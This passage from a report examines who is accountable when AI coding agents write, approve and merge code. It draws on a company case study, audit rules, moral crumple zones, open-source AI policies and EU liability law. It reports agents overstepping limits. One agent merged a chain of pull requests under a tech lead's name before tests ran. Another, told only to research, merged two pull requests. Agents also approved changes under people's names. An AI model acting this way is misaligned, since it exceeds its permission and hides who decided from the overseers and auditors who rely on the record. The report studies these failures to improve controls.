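The six failures under full enforcement all happened on October 14. An agent had split a redesign into a chain of eight pull requests, each building on the one below, and it merged seven of them, each into the one below, in 58 seconds. Each merge changed the code in the next pull request, so six of them merged with approvals for an older version and before their tests had started. GitHub allowed this because its branch protection covered only the main and production branches. The combined change then got a new approval and passed its test before reaching the main branch, as the company's rule required. GitHub's history lists the technical lead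 as the person who made all seven merges, although an agent planned and carried them out.

A merge can also pass Manji's check and still go against what the reviewer decided. On October 16, an engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a figure that would otherwise look valid. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it treated both as ordinary approvals, and the changes merged without the fix. The engineer should have requested changes instead of approving.

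### Whether an agent's approval satisfies separation of duties

Bashi AI needed good records because it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an independent examination of how a company protects its customers' data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) publishes the criteria in *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023). In the text opexxx (2022) reposted as *SOC2 TSC 100A (2017)*, criterion CC8.1 requires a company to authorize, test and approve changes, among other steps. The guidance on another criterion calls for management to separate incompatible duties or, where that isn't practical, to choose alternative controls.

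In 2022, the AICPA revised its guidance on applying the Trust Services Criteria. In *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, the audit firm Wolf & Company takes the revision to mean that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work. But EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) notes that the criteria themselves didn't change and that a company doesn't have to meet every point of the guidance.

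SOC 2 doesn't strictly require a second person to approve each change, but Bashi AI chose to offer that approval as its evidence. If a company tells its auditor that a second person reviews every change, an approval that an agent decided on and submitted under that person's name doesn't meet the description, even though GitHub accepts it. A company could instead disclose that an agent approves low-risk changes and present this as an alternative control, with evidence that it works. It is uncertain whether auditors will accept this. No auditor has yet assessed Bashi AI's agent approvals, which Manji plans to disclose. By the end of the study, 43 changes approved this way had reached production.

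The stakes are higher for software that feeds a public company's accounts. According to the SEC, Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires management to report every year on the company's internal control over financial reporting. Auditors examine that control under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*. KPMG says that when poor change management leads to a material weakness (a flaw serious enough to let a significant error into the accounts), it is often because the same people can both develop software and change the live system. An agent whose account can write, approve and release a billing rule creates the same weakness. Meta keeps code that falls under the Act out of automatic approval.

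Having a second agent approve a change doesn't automatically separate writing from approval. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) adapts an engineering standard on independent verification to agents. It requires that the system running the building agent be unable to start, configure or stop the checking agent, that the builder's tests not count as evidence on their own, and that a person make the release decision. At Bashi AI, Manji's sessions approved the engineers' changes and the engineers' agents didn't control those sessions, which is consistent with the first requirement. But the approving sessions used an account that could also rewrite the gate, and no record shows that a person made the final decision.

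Separate accounts can hide a conflict of duties. PwC's *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* suggests asking whether a company checks for conflicting duties across a whole chain of actions or only within each account. If Ana starts one agent that writes code and another that approves it, a check of each account would find no conflict, even though Ana controls both.

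### When the reviewer takes the blame

A company can require a person's name on every change, but that person may then take the blame without having had much control. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares this to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

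One of Elish's cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought there was too much water. No instrument in the control room directly showed the water level in one crucial tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Early headlines blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse but argues that explaining it by their errors alone leaves out the people who designed the control room and ran the plant.

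In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety driver at the wheel. The software had failed to recognize the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She may well have been watching a video at the time, so she wasn't simply a scapegoat, but her job required her to stay alert for hours in case she had to take over, which was rarely necessary.

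A code reviewer can end up in a similar position if their team expects them to approve more changes than they have time to read. When one of those changes breaks the checkout page, the record lists the reviewer but not the manager who set the pace or the tech lead who configured the agent.

The best argument for naming an accountable person anyway is that otherwise nobody has much reason to check a change, as models by Athey and colleagues and by Huang and colleagues suggest. In the earlier example, a reviewer who bore 1 percent of a possible $2 million loss had reason to put $12 worth of effort into each review.

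But a personal stake helps only if the reviewer can catch faults. Doubling the stake raises the $12 to $24, but if the reviewer has so little time or information that they catch only 1 percent of harmful changes instead of 30 percent, the figure falls to 80 cents even with the doubled stake. Blame can't give a reviewer the missing refund contract or more than ten seconds for the review. Naming an owner is therefore a good rule when the owner has the time to check, access to the relevant facts and the power to refuse, but it mainly creates a scapegoat when they don't. Similarly, under the SOC 2 guidance, companies should hold individuals accountable for their part in internal controls and adjust excessive pressures when assigning those responsibilities.

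### Open-source projects that require a name and projects that refuse the code

Open-source maintainers have to decide whom to hold responsible when the contributor may be a stranger. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* makes the person who submits AI-generated code fully responsible for it. That person must review all of the generated code and make sure it complies with the kernel's license. Every kernel contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line with their name to certify that they have the right to submit the code, and agents may not add this line. The policy took effect with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

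Kernel contributors should also add an "Assisted-by" line, which originally named the agent and its model version. A July 2026 patch, *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, shortened the required label to "LLM." Another proposal that month, *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*, would have deleted the section on attribution and kept the one on human responsibility. Developers evidently disagree about how much it matters which tool helped, but under both proposals a person remains responsible for the result.

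Other projects have banned or restricted AI-generated code. In April 2024, the council of Gentoo, a version of Linux, banned contributions made with AI tools, citing concerns about copyright, quality and ethics. The next month, the NetBSD operating system project adopted a rule that presumes such code is legally tainted and requires written approval from its core team. In June 2025, the QEMU project, whose software lets one computer imitate another, began declining AI-generated contributions because its maintainers didn't think contributors could honestly certify their right to submit code whose copyright status was unclear.

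The kernel project lets contributors judge whether they can legally certify AI-assisted code and holds them responsible if they are wrong, while QEMU made that judgment for everyone by banning such code. A ban also saves reviewers time, because they can close an obviously AI-written pull request without looking for faults in the code.

A ban is hard to enforce because an agent's work often carries no marker. It mostly stops people who are honest about using agents and gives the others a reason to hide their use. The kernel's rule also depends on honesty, but contributors lose less by being honest. Neither rule ensures that contributors understand the code, since someone can sign off on a patch they haven't read, just as Ben's account can approve one.

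For a small project with few reviewers, a ban may be worth its drawbacks. Companies want the agents' work, so they can rarely ban it, and the kernel's approach is the more useful model for them. A company can also give the person who signs paid time to read the code, which the kernel project can't.

### What contracts and EU law say

The companies that sell coding agents generally make the customer responsible for the output. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) compared the terms of seven providers with the documentation of four coding agents and the controls that apply to their work. They found nothing in the documentation that records whether a customer did the checking the terms require. This finding needs some caution because other readers refuted five of their eight original claims that something was missing.

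Cursor's terms make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions and for all the risks of using them. Cursor also offers a product that evaluates pull requests and approves the low-risk ones. These are compatible, since a person can delegate a task and still answer for it, but the resulting approval doesn't show whether the user evaluated anything. GitHub's terms tell individual users to review, test and validate AI output before using it, but Farrag and Saber found no such duty in the three documents they searched for volume-license customers.

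Contracts like these settle responsibility between a company and its supplier. Two recent EU laws put most of the responsibility toward the public on the manufacturer, which is broadly whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. Neither law makes an exception for code an agent wrote.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| September 11, 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
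| December 9, 2026 | New Product Liability Directive: covers products placed on the market after this date |
| December 11, 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: most other requirements |

Suppose a company sells an internet-connected oven and lets an agent merge a change to its temperature-control software. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the company must still assess the oven's security risks, choose outside components carefully, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that normally lasts at least five years. If attackers are exploiting a flaw in the oven, the company must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of finding out. Breaking the main requirements can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

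The new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by December 9, 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. If a defect in an oven's software starts a kitchen fire, the manufacturer is liable even if nobody was careless, so showing that an engineer approved the change in good faith does little to help it. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and will presume a defect if it doesn't comply. Records of how a change was tested and approved could therefore matter in court.

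These laws wouldn't help the customers whose refunds were too small. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data that people don't use only for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial losses. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't normally cover an ordinary shopping website either. The customers would have to rely on their contract with the shop or on consumer law.

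Both laws also largely exempt open-source software developed outside a business. A volunteer who signs off on a kernel patch takes responsibility within the project but doesn't become a manufacturer. A company that sells an oven running Linux is a manufacturer, and is responsible for the whole product. The company mostly decides how to assign blame among its staff, so even after it has fully compensated its customers, an employee can end up in a moral crumple zone, blamed for a failure they had little control over.

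### Recording who decided

Manji's first remedy is to give agents their own accounts, so that the record distinguishes an agent's actions from a person's. That isn't enough on GitHub, where permission to open pull requests also allows an account to submit reviews, so the merge gate has to count only people's approvals. A team can arrange this by listing only people in the code owners file and requiring an owner's approval for every merge. Agents can still write, comment and merge. The code owners file is in the repository, so changing it should need a person's approval too. GitHub's option to count Copilot's approvals would work against this arrangement wherever the company wants a person to decide.

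The second remedy is a record of who made each decision, kept where the agent can't write to it. An agent's note that "Ben agreed" is only the agent's statement. An approval from an account that no agent can use is much better evidence that Ben agreed.

Kainan and Hershman, who work at the software company JFrog, propose a signed record for each change that lists the agent sessions, models and tools behind it, along with an accountable owner. A company's release system could refuse any change that lacks this record. The record would make it much easier to find out how an agent arrived at a change after its session has ended. However, the signature proves only that nobody has altered the record since it was signed, so the contents could still be false. The format requires an owner but makes human reviewers optional, and in the sample entry the same person is both owner and reviewer. A company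 that needs separation of duties would have to add a rule that these be different people. Kainan and Hershman report no results from using the design.

The third remedy is to put the controls where agents can't change them. Of 45 standing corrections that Bashi AI had written for its agents, 35 existed only as text. In August, an agent told to do research and take no action merged two pull requests. As at Whelk, a limit on the server works better than an instruction, but Bashi AI's ten-second merge shows that the limit can fail if its settings aren't protected. If only people can change those settings, someone has to be available in an emergency, and the company should log each change with the reason for it.

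Bashi AI has not tested most of this. It had adopted only one of the eight practices on Manji's checklist during the study, and three days after the study ended, its agents were still using Manji's account.

Even an approval that certainly came from Ben shows only that he clicked a button. Manji suggests that a team should state what an approval means. At Bashi AI, it meant that the engineer had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, but had not necessarily read every line. Ben could also write a sentence about what he checked, such as "compared the rounding with the refund contract." If the refunds later turn out to be wrong, whoever investigates will know to start with the contract.
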